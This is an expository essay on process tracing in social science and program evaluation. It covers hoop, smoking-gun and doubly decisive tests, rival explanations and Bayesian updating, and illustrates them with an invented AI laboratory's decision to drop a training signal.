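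No single clue proves that the horse did it, so Collier combines weaker tests into the equivalent of a doubly decisive one. Hoop tests rule out Simpson and suicide, and four clues point to the horse, though only the knife might be stronger than straw-in-the-wind evidence. He points out that the conclusion rests mainly on ruling out the other two explanations and only secondarily on the evidence against the horse. As with Scriven's method, the conclusion could therefore be wrong if the list of possible explanations is incomplete.

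Collier's argument for ruling out Simpson also has a gap. The curry is good evidence that Simpson did not drug the boy, but it clears him of the killing only if we assume that whoever drugged the boy was also responsible for the death. Simpson could have run into Straker outdoors by chance. Much of the work in a hoop test is stating exactly which claim would fail if the evidence were missing.

The lame sheep played no part in Straker's death, but they matter because a man planning a delicate operation on a horse might well practice on sheep first. Collier calls such a by-product an auxiliary outcome and expects this kind of evidence to yield only straws in the wind.

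### The tests applied to the training signal

Collier recommends that investigators who don't know where to begin write a narrative or timeline before choosing tests. He also insists on describing each moment accurately before discussing causes. One of his examples is Tannenwald's 1999 study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since the Second World War. She argues that horror at their use in 1945 grew into a taboo that restrained later governments. Before she could weigh the taboo against other explanations, she had to show that the horror was real and amounted to a taboo, and how widespread it was.

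The investigator must first establish what changed at the laboratory and when. The June system card gives the date of an announcement, but the configuration files for each training run would show the last model that the laboratory trained with the signal. Until the investigator has established these facts, it is not worth testing the claim that the paper contributed to the signal's removal before the June release.

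| Evidence | Test | If the investigator finds it | If the investigator does not | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory removed the signal after its staff first learned of the paper's findings | Hoop | The claim survives, as does every rival that dates from the same spring | The claim is false | Staff may have seen a draft before March |
| The system card cites the paper as the reason for the removal | Smoking gun | Confidence in the claim rises sharply | Confidence falls a little, since a card need not give reasons | The laboratory may prefer to credit safety research than to admit that it was saving money |
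| Training staff attended a talk by the paper's authors | Straw in the wind | Confidence rises slightly | Confidence falls slightly | Staff go to many talks, and can read a paper without going to one |

The hoop test should be that the change came after somebody at the laboratory first learned of the findings, rather than after publication. Researchers often circulate drafts, and a laboratory that acted on a draft before publication would fail a test based on the publication date even though the paper had caused the change.

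The citation in the system card is similar to Straker's knife. It is a smoking gun if laboratories name outside papers as reasons only when those papers influenced their decisions. It is closer to a straw in the wind if they do so out of courtesy, or because a safety reason looks better than a financial one. A private message in which the training lead gives a colleague the same reason before the decision would be stronger evidence.

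### How strong a test is

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that a test always combines a fact from the case with a generalization from outside it. One of his examples comes from Theda Skocpol, who argued in her work on revolutions that peasants cannot form strong village communities without some land and some freedom from landlords and officials. Prussian peasants east of the Elbe had tiny plots at most, and their landlords supervised them closely. If the generalization and these facts are right, it follows that those peasants lacked strong village communities.

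A strong hoop test needs a generalization of the form "this cannot happen without that". A strong smoking-gun test needs one of the form "this trace could not exist unless that had happened". For example, we are sure that Abraham Lincoln lived because nothing else could account for the mass of records about him. If the best available generalization is only usually true, the investigator has a straw-in-the-wind test.

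Social science has few laws of that strength, but Mahoney points out that truisms will do. For example, nobody can act on findings they have never heard of, which makes an excellent hoop test. He also thinks that several straws together can justify a good deal of confidence, because a false claim might pass one weak test by luck but is unlikely to pass many. This works best if the straws come from separate sources. If three engineers remember the researchers' talk because they discussed it over the same lunch, their accounts are not much better evidence than one.

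Van Evera, quoted by Mahoney, wrote that passing a hoop test leaves a theory "in limbo". Mahoney agrees that passing never confirms a claim but argues that it can still count in the claim's favor, depending on how rare the required evidence is. For example, the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women have relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, women there should be comparatively literate and long-lived, and they are. Few places as poor as Kerala meet this condition, so the test is hard to pass, and passing it supports the claim.

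Similarly, failing a smoking-gun test weakens a claim more if the evidence is common. Severe undernutrition would prove that people in Kerala eat too few calories. It is widespread in India and other poor countries but comparatively rare in Kerala. Its rarity doesn't disprove the claim, since people can eat too little without becoming severely undernourished, but it counts quite heavily against it.

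By this standard, the hoop test in the table is easy. Laboratories change many things every month, and anything this one changed between March and June would have passed. A more specific claim gives a harder hoop test. If the claim is that the training team repeated the paper's experiment on its own model in April and acted on the result, the team must have run that experiment in April. Very few laboratories run that particular experiment in any given month, so finding it would support the claim considerably. The specific claim is also easier to refute, so an investigator learns more from testing it.

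The strength of the citation test depends on the laboratory's usual practice. A missing citation would be a bad sign for the claim if the laboratory's earlier cards gave a source for every change in training, but it would be almost no evidence against it if the cards never explain anything.

### From one step to the whole chain

So far the tests have mostly been about whether something happened. To show that one event caused another, Mahoney looks for a step between them and uses the logic of necessary and sufficient conditions.

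| Claim about the cause | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| It was necessary for the outcome | Find a step that was enough to produce the outcome. The cause must have been necessary for that step | Find a step that was necessary for the outcome, and show that the cause was necessary for that step |
| It was sufficient for the outcome | Find a step that was necessary for the outcome. The cause must have been sufficient for that step | Find a step that was enough to produce the outcome, and show that the cause was sufficient for that step |

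The hoop test for a necessary cause, the least obvious of these, uses a step that guarantees the outcome. If the outcome cannot happen without the cause, neither can the step. So if an investigator finds that the step could have happened without the cause, the cause was not necessary for the outcome.

Barrington Moore's account of English democracy illustrates the smoking-gun test for a necessary cause. Moore argued that the enclosure movement, between 1760 and 1832, was necessary for England's later parliamentary democracy. The intermediate step in his argument was the disappearance of the traditional peasantry. He compared Germany, Japan, Russia, China and India, and concluded that no country in that era became democratic while it still had a powerful traditional peasantry. He then argued from English history that the peasantry there would have survived without the enclosures. If both points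 are right, the enclosures were necessary for English democracy.

Mahoney illustrates a sufficient cause with a medical examiner who concludes that a knife wound was enough to kill, because the wound was enough to cut the jugular vein and the cut vein was enough to kill.

Suppose no one at the laboratory may change how a model is trained without a test result to justify it. A test was then necessary for the removal. If the training team would not have run one that spring without the paper, the paper was necessary for the removal in June. The investigator still has to judge what would have happened without the paper, but it is easier to find out whether a team would have run one experiment in April than whether a company would eventually have changed its training. Mahoney makes the general point that connections between events are usually easier to see when the events are close together in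 time.

None of this fits a single contributor that was neither necessary nor sufficient, like the short circuit in Mackie's house fire. But Mahoney's rules for sufficient causes allow the cause to be a combination, so an investigator can test whether the paper and the conditions that helped it were together enough to produce the removal. That test does not show whether the other conditions would have been enough without the paper.

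### Looking for a doubly decisive item

The table for the training signal has no doubly decisive test. A log showing that training staff opened the paper before the decision would not qualify. It very probably exists if the claim is true, but it could also exist if the claim is false, because engineers open many papers that change nothing.

An investigator seeking uniqueness would look for an odd detail. Wang (2026) argues that different causes may produce the same general type of outcome but typically leave different features in it, and proposes testing causal claims against those features as a partial solution to the problem of judging causes within one case. Suppose the paper under investigation recommended a substitute for the signal and, through a typing error, gave the wrong threshold for it. If the laboratory's new training code contains the same wrong number, the paper's influence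 is the only easy explanation. The absence of the error would not show that the paper had no influence, because the laboratory could have heeded its warning and written its own substitute.

Doubly decisive evidence is rare partly because of a trade-off. A trace that is certain to appear if a claim is true has to be fairly general, and rival explanations tend to leave general traces too. A trace unusual enough to exclude every rival is usually a detail that could easily have been absent even if the claim were true.

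A laboratory could reduce the problem by requiring a signed statement of reasons for every change in training. The investigator would then be sure that a statement existed and could check whether it named the paper. Even so, a manager may write down the reason that sounds best, or may not know that an engineer's proposal came from the paper.

Collier cites Bennett's view that a single decisive test is rare in social science but that several tests may together be decisive. In the laboratory's case, investigators might combine the access log, the copied typing error, and records showing that neither the customer's complaint nor the competitor's announcement reached the training team before the decision. Mahoney adds that passing several difficult hoop tests can support a hypothesis almost as strongly as passing a smoking-gun test.

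### Unique evidence and contradictory evidence

In Collier's table, a claim that passes a doubly decisive test eliminates all its rivals. Critics of the four-test scheme object that this confuses evidence that no other explanation predicts with evidence that shows the other explanations to be false. For example, film of a suspect committing a burglary clears the other suspects only if there was one burglar.

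The copied typing error is unique evidence in this sense, because nothing about the laboratory's budget would lead anybody to expect it. But it doesn't contradict the claim that a manager wanted to drop the signal to save money, and the manager may also have played a part. The investigator has to judge the cost explanation on evidence about the manager. Mahoney reaches a related conclusion, that even when one item seems to confirm one explanation and refute the others, the investigator is running a separate test on each explanation, and each test relies on a different generalization.

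Some explanations do contradict each other. The laboratory may have decided to remove the signal before anyone there had heard of the paper's findings, or afterward. A reliable date for the decision would be decisive evidence between these two accounts. Even if the decision came afterward, the date would show only that the paper could have caused it, not that it did.

Critics therefore want investigators to ask whether the explanations they are considering make predictions that cannot both come true, as well as asking how certain and how unique each piece of evidence is. If both predictions can come true, confirming one explanation is no reason to reject the other.

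### Relations among rivals

Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are extremely rare in social science, even though existing guides to process tracing gave explicit advice only for them. She reanalyzed Kenneth Schultz's well-known study of the Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which Britain and France came close to war over an outpost on the upper Nile. She found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once a researcher worked out how the competing explanations were related.

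Her framework has four relations between explanations: exclusive, coincident, congruent and inclusive. Exclusive explanations cannot both be true. If one person says that the paper contributed to the removal and another says that cost was the only cause, good evidence that the paper contributed is evidence against the second explanation. The effects on rivals in Collier's table apply as written to exclusive explanations.

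Coincident explanations work independently. Suppose the training team asked for the removal because of the paper, while a manager who had never heard of the paper asked for it because of the cost. Evidence about the team's reasons has no bearing on the manager's, so an investigator who stopped after finding the team's messages would correctly identify the paper's role but miss the manager's concern about cost.

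Congruent explanations interact to produce the outcome. The manager may have approved the change because it both removed a fault and saved money, when neither reason alone would have been enough. Evidence that the paper influenced the decision should then do little or nothing to weaken the cost explanation. That evidence may strengthen the cost explanation if the investigator knows that this manager never approves a change on safety grounds alone.

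Cost thus appears under three of the headings, depending partly on how the claim is worded and partly on what happened at the laboratory. An investigator can fix the wording before starting. But the records may be the only way to tell whether two causes worked separately or together, so the investigator may have to revise a judgment about how the rival explanations are related as the evidence comes in. Collier accepted this need in a 2019 addendum, where he called his article an initial framing and wrote that the tests are far more valuable with Zaks's wider range of relations.

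The word "inclusive" suggests that one explanation contains another, as when the customer complained because its staff had read the paper. An investigator who listed that complaint as a rival explanation would have counted evidence of the paper's influence as evidence against that influence.

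## Putting probabilities on the tests, since 2014

Collier's table of the four tests describes the effect of each result in words such as "slightly" and "substantially", so two investigators can agree on every word and still end up with very different confidence in a claim. With Bayes' rule, investigators can use numbers instead. Political scientists had used the rule as a metaphor for process tracing since at least 1999, but it was only in the 2010s that some proposed writing down the probabilities and doing the arithmetic.

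### Bayes' rule

Probability here means degree of confidence. A probability of 0.30 that the paper contributed to the laboratory's decision is a degree of confidence about that one paper. A 30 percent success rate among similar papers would be a sensible reason for choosing the number, but the number is not itself a success rate.

The investigator needs three probabilities. The prior is confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence. Sensitivity is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and Type I error is the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule combines the three into the posterior, the confidence in the claim after seeing the evidence.

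Write C for the claim and E for the evidence. There are two ways to work out the probability that both are true. One can start from the claim and multiply P(C) by P(E given C), or start from the evidence and multiply P(E) by P(C given E). The answers must be equal. The same reasoning applies to "not C", the possibility that the claim is false. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form of Bayes' rule:

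P(C given E) / P(not C given E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by Type I error. A probability of 0.30 equals odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, so odds of 7 become 7/8, or 0.875.

If the investigator looks for the evidence and does not find it, the ratio is one minus sensitivity, divided by one minus Type I error.

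In an appendix to Bennett and Checkel's book, Bennett applied Bayes' rule to Tannenwald's study of the nuclear taboo, using made-up numbers. He gave the taboo a prior of 0.40 as the explanation of why American leaders did not use nuclear weapons in a given crisis. If the taboo was the explanation, the leaders would very probably have raised moral objections in their meetings (0.90), but they might well have raised them even if it was not (0.70). Finding the objections raises confidence only to 0.46, while finding none lowers it to 0.18. Advocates of using the weapons would seldom complain on the record that the taboo had constrained them (0.20), but they would hardly ever do so if it had not (0.05). Finding such a complaint raises confidence from 0.40 to 0.73.

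Newcomers often find it odd that the evidence with the lower sensitivity has the larger effect. When evidence turns up, only the ratio of its sensitivity to its false positive rate matters. That ratio is 4 for rates of 0.20 and 0.05, but about 1.3 for rates of 0.90 and 0.70.

### The four tests as parts of a square

Every possible piece of evidence has a sensitivity and a Type I error, both between 0 and 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a square. The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs drew this square, with Type I error along the bottom and sensitivity up the side, and Bennett reprinted it.

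The two probabilities are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so evidence there does not help judge the claim. Hoop tests lie above the diagonal near the top right corner, where the evidence is likely either way but almost certain if the claim is true. Smoking-gun tests lie above the diagonal near the bottom left corner, where the evidence is unlikely either way but much more likely if the claim is true. Doubly decisive tests are in the top left corner, and straws in the wind are close to the diagonal. The table uses Humphreys and Jacobs's example of each test and starts from a prior of 0.50.

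| Test | Type I error | Sensitivity | Ratio if found | Posterior if found | Posterior if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The regions have no sharp borders. Bennett points out that a gun in the suspect's hand is weaker evidence if the killing took place at a shooting range, because innocent people with guns are more common there, which moves the point to the right.

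Below the diagonal, the evidence is more likely if the claim is false, so finding it lowers confidence in the claim. The same four regions appear there as tests of the opposite claim. Searching for evidence and not finding it also works as a test of the opposite claim. For example, failing to find a smoking gun for a claim supports its denial only a little, as passing a hoop test would.

### Three pieces of evidence about the signal

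For the invented laboratory, the claim is that the outside paper, alone or together with other causes, contributed to the laboratory's decision to remove the training signal before the June release. An investigator who knows that laboratories change their training for many reasons, and that most papers change nothing, might give this claim a prior probability of 0.30.

The laboratory's records show that the change came after the paper. The investigator gives this evidence a probability of 0.98 if the claim is true, allowing for a leaked draft or a misdated file, and 0.60 if the claim is false, because the change could easily have come after March anyway. The likelihood ratio is 1.63, which raises the odds that the claim is true from 0.43 to 0.70, and the probability from 0.30 to 0.41. If the change had come before the paper, the ratio would have been 0.02 to 0.40, or 0.05, and the probability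 would have fallen to about 0.02.

Next, the system card cites the paper as the reason for the change. Many cards give no reasons, so the investigator sets sensitivity at 0.40. A laboratory would seldom credit a paper that had played no part, though it might do so to look responsible, so the investigator sets Type I error at 0.04. The ratio of the two is 10, which raises the odds to 7 and confidence from 0.41 to 0.875. If the card had not mentioned the paper, confidence would have fallen only to 0.30, because even when a paper does cause such a change, the card usually doesn't cite it.

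Then a former employee produces an internal proposal to drop the signal, dated before the paper. Such a proposal is unlikely if the paper contributed (0.05), because it would mean the laboratory was already moving toward the change. If the paper played no part, someone at the laboratory must have had the idea independently and may well have written it down before March (0.50). The ratio of 0.1 cancels the effect of the citation and returns confidence to 0.41.

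The investigator can consider the three items in any order and get the same answer, because the order of multiplication does not matter. An investigator who began with a prior of 0.10 would finish at 0.15, and one who began at 0.50 would finish at 0.62. Some of the evidence supports the claim and some counts against it, and these two investigators end about as far apart as they began.

Strong evidence would bring observers who start with different probabilities closer together. In Bennett's example, one observer gives a coin a probability of 0.01 of having two heads and another gives it 0.50. After ten heads in a row, the first observer's probability rises to 0.91 and the second's to 0.999. But both observers agree on how likely heads is with each kind of coin. People who study decisions inside organizations often also disagree about how likely the evidence is under each explanation, and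 more evidence may then fail to bring them to agreement.

### Several rivals, one Type I error

The claim can be false in many ways, and the evidence may be much more likely in some of them than in others. Type I error is therefore the average probability of the evidence under the rival explanations, weighted by the probability of each rival. The investigator has narrowed the rivals in this table to three. Under each, the laboratory would have removed the signal when it did even without the paper. The middle columns give the probability of each item of evidence under each explanation.

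| Explanation | Prior | Change came after the paper | Card cites the paper | Earlier proposal | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper contributed | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Cost | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| The laboratory's own discovery | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| The competitor's announcement | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Cost accounts for half of the 0.70 that the rivals share, the laboratory's own discovery for 30 percent and the competitor for 20 percent. The average probability of the timing under the rivals is therefore 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.60. The competitor's announcement came in April and so predicted the timing best, which raises its share of the rivals' probability from 20 to 33 percent. The investigator has to use the new shares when averaging the probabilities of a citation. Here the update hardly matters,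 since it changes that average only from 0.042 to 0.040, but it matters a great deal when one item of evidence has nearly eliminated a rival.

The average also hides a difference between the rival explanations that a funder would want to know about. The citation is 20 times as likely if the paper contributed as it would be if the laboratory had found the fault itself, but less than 7 times as likely as it would be if the motive had been cost. By the end, cost is almost as probable an explanation as the paper.

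In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman therefore advise against testing a claim against its bare denial. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. If A is innocent, the glove is fairly likely when the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, but quite unlikely when the only other suspect is a stranger. Nobody can say how probable the glove is if "A did not do it" without specifying who else might have.

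Evidence that fits an explanation can still make it less likely. Bennett imagines two equally likely suspects in a killing, a trained assassin who might have used any of ten weapons, including a gun, and a jealous lover who could have used only a gun or a knife. The victim was shot, which is consistent with the assassin's guilt but lowers its probability from one in two to one in six, because the lover would have been five times as likely as the assassin to use a gun.

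### Evidence that repeats itself

Now suppose that the press office, which approved the wording of the system card, also sends a journalist a statement crediting the paper. An office that has credited the paper once will almost certainly do so again, whether or not the credit is deserved. Given the card, the statement has a probability of perhaps 0.90 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false, so the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 0.875. Multiplying the odds by 10 again would wrongly raise it to nearly 0.99.

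The investigator has to judge each new item of evidence assuming the earlier items are already known. The 0.50 should therefore be the probability of finding an earlier proposal at a laboratory whose card credits the paper even though the paper played no part. A laboratory that already had its own proposal might be less likely to credit an outsider. If so, 0.50 is too high, and the proposal is weaker evidence against the claim than it seemed.

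Fairfield and Charman applied the rule in a study of a 2005 Chilean reform that ended a tax subsidy for the rich. A former president and a finance ministry official gave similar accounts of why the right-wing opposition had accepted it. Whatever the opposition's real reason was, the two had surely discussed the reform with each other, so Fairfield and Charman counted their statements as one piece of evidence.

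They also distinguish this kind of dependence from cause and effect. If someone draws two marbles from an urn of two red marbles and one black one, without looking at the first, and the second is black, the first must be red, although the second draw could not have affected the first. Similarly, an interview in December can make an article from the previous May unsurprising, because the person interviewed may have read it. Looking for "independent sources" is good practice, but whether two sources are independent depends on which explanation is true.

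When the evidence is testimony, Fairfield and Charman treat it as the fact that a particular source made a statement, not as the content of the statement. The investigator then asks how likely the press office would be to credit the paper under each explanation. A single rating of the office's honesty would not work, because its reasons for stretching the truth are different if the laboratory was really saving money.

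Updating probabilities is harder when people disagree about whether a source can be trusted. Bennett notes that ordinary updating assumes everyone knows what the evidence is. When it is unclear how to interpret the evidence, each new item may change an investigator's view of the earlier ones, and some proposed methods for handling this give different answers depending on the order in which the evidence is considered. Fairfield and Charman reject any such method, and tell investigators whose answer changes with the order to look for a mistake.

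### When a record is missing

Probabilities also help researchers judge whether a gap in the records means that a step never happened, which was a problem for Scriven's method. Bennett breaks sensitivity down into the chance that the process produced a trace, the chance that people kept it and made it available, and the effort the researcher put into finding it.

For example, if the paper contributed, the chance that the training lead mentioned it in a message to a colleague might be 0.90. The chance that the message survived might be 0.50, and the chance that an outsider would be allowed to see it 0.40. Sensitivity is the product of the three, or 0.18. If messages like this almost never exist when the claim is false, finding none lowers confidence from 0.41 to about 0.36. For an investigator with complete records, sensitivity would be 0.90, and finding none would lower confidence to below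 0.07.

Bennett's real-world example is the search for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. In 2003 it was not entirely unreasonable to think that evidence was lacking because Saddam Hussein was hiding it. This explanation was no longer reasonable after the US Army had occupied the country and searched for months.

### The rival nobody listed

The posteriors in the table add up to one because the investigator has assumed that one of the four explanations is true. If the true explanation is missing from the list, its share of the probability goes to the four listed, and all of them look more probable than they are.

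Suppose the investigator now learns that the laboratory moved to new training software in the spring, and that the software did not support the signal. Fairfield and Charman say that an investigator who thinks of a new explanation must start over and reassign the priors. The investigator gives the software a prior of 0.10 and scales the others down by a tenth. If the software was the reason, the change would probably have come after March (0.80), a card crediting the paper would be unlikely (0.05), and an earlier proposal to drop the signal would be almost certain (0.95), because somebody would have planned the move. Confidence that the paper contributed falls from 0.41 to 0.32, confidence in the cost explanation falls to 0.28, and confidence in the software explanation is 0.23.

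The paper is still about 1.1 times as probable an explanation as cost. An unlisted rival therefore distorts a comparison between two listed explanations less than it distorts an estimate of how probable either one is.

One could reserve some probability for "something else", but would then have to estimate how likely the evidence would be under an explanation that nobody has described. In the worst case, the unknown cause would have made the evidence certain. If 0.10 had been reserved for such a cause when only the timing and the citation were known, confidence in the claim would have been 0.48 instead of 0.875. That is too pessimistic, since hardly any cause would make a laboratory certain to credit a paper it had not used, but it shows how much the 0.875 depended on assuming that the list of explanations was complete.

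### Measuring evidence in decibels

When Bennett wrote his appendix, he could find no full example of process tracing with explicit priors and numerical updating. Fairfield and Charman supplied one, using Fairfield's earlier research on the Chilean reform. She had argued that the opposition gave in because of an "equity appeal". The opposition's presidential candidate had blamed the government for inequality during the 2005 campaign, and the president responded by challenging the opposition to end a subsidy that favored the rich.

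They compared this explanation with three rivals, using six observations. One rival was that Chile's party system encourages cooperation, and another was that wealthy supporters of the opposition no longer had many assets that qualified for the subsidy. To judge how likely an observation was under each explanation, they imagined that the explanation was true and asked how surprising the observation would be.

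They expressed the results in decibels, the unit for the loudness of sound. The weight of a piece of evidence is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20, and a ratio of 1 is zero. They argue that people perceive loudness and brightness on roughly this kind of scale, and may judge evidence better on it too. The scale also lets one add weights instead of multiplying ratios. In the laboratory's case, the prior is −3.7 decibels, the timing adds 2.1, the citation adds 10 and the earlier proposal subtracts 10. The total is about −1.6 decibels, which is a probability of 0.41, as before.

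People in the government had told Fairfield that the ruling coalition considered ending the subsidy on several earlier occasions but always gave up because the right resisted. She and Charman gave this 30 decibels in favor of the equity appeal over the party system, since the party system had been the same then. They gave it only 3 decibels over the explanation based on dwindling assets, which is also consistent with earlier resistance. The joint statement by the former president and the official added 10 decibels against each rival explanation. With equal priors for the three explanations, these two items alone give the equity appeal a probability of about 0.95, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to the dwindling-assets explanation.

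Fairfield and Charman suggest treating about 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, as decisive. That is roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. The threshold is far stricter than statistical custom. A positive result from a conventional significance test, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, has a ratio of 16, or about 12 decibels. If confidence starts at 0.30, a ratio of 16 raises it to 0.87 and a ratio of 1,000 to 0.998.

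By their standard, neither the citation in the system card nor Bennett's complaint about the taboo (6 decibels) is a smoking gun. With a sensitivity of 0.40, a single item would need a Type I error of 0.0004 to reach 30 decibels. The copied typing error might meet that requirement, but little else in the laboratory's case would. However, an investigator can also reach 30 decibels by adding up several smaller weights, provided that the items do not repeat each other.

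Fairfield and Charman would drop the names of the four tests, since evidence differs only in degree. Befani (2021) keeps the names in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, a guide for evaluators. But she reports that people in her workshops tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns, which helped persuade her that the method needed the mathematics. She lets evaluators choose verbal levels of confidence that stand for ranges of probability.

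### Does the arithmetic help?

Fairfield and Charman acknowledged that no procedure turns an interview into a probability, whereas in physics a theory and a description of the instrument determine how likely each measurement is. One or two days of training had not been enough for their students, and they warned that a learner's reasoning may get worse before it gets better. Their analysis of one Chilean reform was longer than the whole of Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. Assigning probabilities adds little when the evidence is overwhelming, and when the evidence is weak and mixed, small changes in the probabilities can reverse the result.

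Zaks (2020) went further in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, examining four claims that supporters make for the method: that it lets researchers draw conclusions while moving back and forth between theory and evidence, that the order of the evidence does not matter, that it makes researchers take rival explanations seriously, and that it guards against confirmation bias and explanations invented after the fact. She concluded that the method offers a useful framework for moving back and forth, but that in its current state it introduces more bias than it corrects in many respects. She also counted the time spent learning it as a drawback.

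Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied with a much more favorable view and tried to clarify several points, including what it means for explanations to be mutually exclusive. In a supplement, they pointed out that Bayes' rule only rearranges the ordinary rule for the probability that two things are both true, so it holds for any explanations.

That is correct, but it is hard to word the explanations so that exactly one of them is true. If the paper and the cost worked together, as in Zaks's congruent explanations, they are not alternatives. Bayesians handle this by treating "the paper alone", "the cost alone" and "both" as three explanations.

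The choice can change the result a great deal. A proposal written before March is unlikely if the paper alone caused the change (say 0.02), but quite likely if cost also contributed (0.50). The sensitivity of 0.05 in the example is a weighted average of these, and it makes sense only if the investigator thinks cost also contributed in about 6 percent of the cases in which the paper did. An investigator who considers a combination as likely as the paper alone should use 0.26. The proposal then lowers confidence from 0.875 to 0.78, rather than to 0.41.

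In *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, Zaks (2022) tried the method on the simplest case she could think of, a murder with two suspects. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene, a receipt placed Bertrand in a restaurant elsewhere that evening, and the victim's phone held a message from Bertrand asking for paperwork to be dropped off near the scene. She gave equal priors to three explanations: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to Adam. Her estimates produced a probability of 0.92 that the two had conspired. She found this alarming because no evidence connected the suspects with each other or directly with the killing.

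In her numbers, the car and the receipt are equally likely whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand, so the whole difference between those explanations comes from the message, which she judged 12 times as likely if there was a plot. The equal priors matter just as much, because they set the probability of a detailed conspiracy at one in three before any evidence. With a prior of 0.03 for the plot and the rest split equally, the same evidence gives a probability of 0.42. She also left out the possibility that somebody else killed the victim. The example is therefore more a warning than an objection to Bayes' rule, since it shows how easily a careful person can get a confident answer from a short list of explanations and convenient priors.

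Zaks also asked what to do when the probability of a piece of evidence "depends". Bertrand's receipt is unlikely if he killed on impulse, but less unlikely if he planned the murder and lent somebody his card. Mathematically, this is the same as having several rival explanations, and the investigator can average over the two possibilities. But each average requires the investigator to guess the weights, and an analysis with a dozen such guesses may be no easier to check than a narrative.

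In *A Seminal Achievement*, part of a symposium on Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett (2022) argued that even researchers who prefer not to assign numbers would find the logic clearer in the book. He cited Humphreys's remark that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgments that researchers had to make anyway.

Fairfield and Charman see its main value in training intuition and showing where people disagree. If one investigator thinks laboratories credit 4 percent of the papers they have not used, and another thinks they credit 20 percent, the citation raises the first investigator's probability that the paper mattered from 0.41 to 0.875, but the second's only from 0.41 to 0.58. Instead of arguing about whether the paper mattered, they can then check the laboratory's earlier system cards for papers it credited for changes it had already made.

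## Contribution tracing in program evaluation, since 2013

Program evaluators took up process tracing at about the time political scientists began to quantify it. Charities and aid agencies often pay for campaigns to change one government's policy, which leaves evaluators without a control group. Befani credits Claire Hutchings of Oxfam with the first use of process tracing, to Befani's knowledge, to evaluate a development program. In 2013 the evaluator Gavin Stedman-Bryce reported on Oxfam Great Britain's part in a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, by Punton and Welle, discusses his report and another early evaluation of whether an index of governments' commitment to fighting hunger had changed policy in Tanzania.

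Befani reworked the Ghana evaluation with Bayes' rule. In *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) used the evaluation to demonstrate a method they called contribution tracing. They argued that existing approaches often gave evaluators too little guidance on what data to collect and how to judge it. In contribution tracing, evaluators state how confident they are in a claim about a program's contribution, test the claim with process-tracing evidence, and then state their confidence again.

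### Joining process tracing to contribution analysis

Contribution analysis, which Mayne founded, starts from a theory of change, an account of the steps by which a program should produce its results and the conditions each step needs. Evaluators check whether the steps happened and the conditions held, and look for other influences on the result. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014), Befani and Mayne pointed out that the approach does not set out in detail what evidence to collect or how much each item proves. They used the tests from process tracing to fill this gap.

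In one hypothetical example, a program trains teachers to support girls better in class, and two years later girls' test scores have risen. The training may have helped, but a nearby garment factory may also have closed, leaving girls with more time to study.

Befani and Mayne begin with hoop tests for every possible cause. If the training raised scores across the region, it must have reached many teachers, and the girls should give their teachers neutral to positive ratings. Praise would prove little, since the girls might be afraid to criticize a teacher, but widespread complaints would count heavily against the training as the cause. If the factory's closure raised scores, the factory must have closed, it must have employed many girls, and those girls must have gained free time rather than taken other jobs or done more housework.

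This order saves effort. If no factory closed, the evaluators can drop that explanation without interviewing anyone about it. If the training reached only a few teachers, the evaluators may be able to stop altogether.

Evaluators then apply smoking-gun tests to each remaining cause separately. For example, a girl might describe a classroom exercise that appears only in the training materials. This would show that the training had reached her classroom, but it would not be evidence about the factory. Befani and Mayne therefore treat "Did the training contribute?" and "Is this the only plausible explanation?" as different questions that require different tests. They reserve the second for evaluators who are confident they have good evidence on all the relevant causes, and few evaluators of a policy campaign could claim that.

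### How an evaluator traces a contribution

An evaluator of the invented laboratory would first narrow the claim. Befani rejects claims such as "the programme had benefits", because even a disastrous program probably benefits somebody. The evaluator would therefore test the claim that the training team repeated the paper's experiment in April and removed the signal because of the result.

The evaluator then lists the evidence to look for. Some evaluators distinguish evidence they would "love to see" (a smoking gun) from evidence they would "hate not to see" (a hoop test). They would hate not to see a file of results from April, because the claim could hardly be true without the experiment. They would love to see a decision memo that gives the result as its reason. The evaluator also lists evidence for rival explanations, such as an earlier plan to save money by dropping the signal.

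For each item of evidence, the evaluator estimates sensitivity and Type I error. Suppose she estimates a 0.60 chance of finding the memo if the claim is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false. If her prior confidence in the claim is 0.50, finding the memo would raise it to 0.92.

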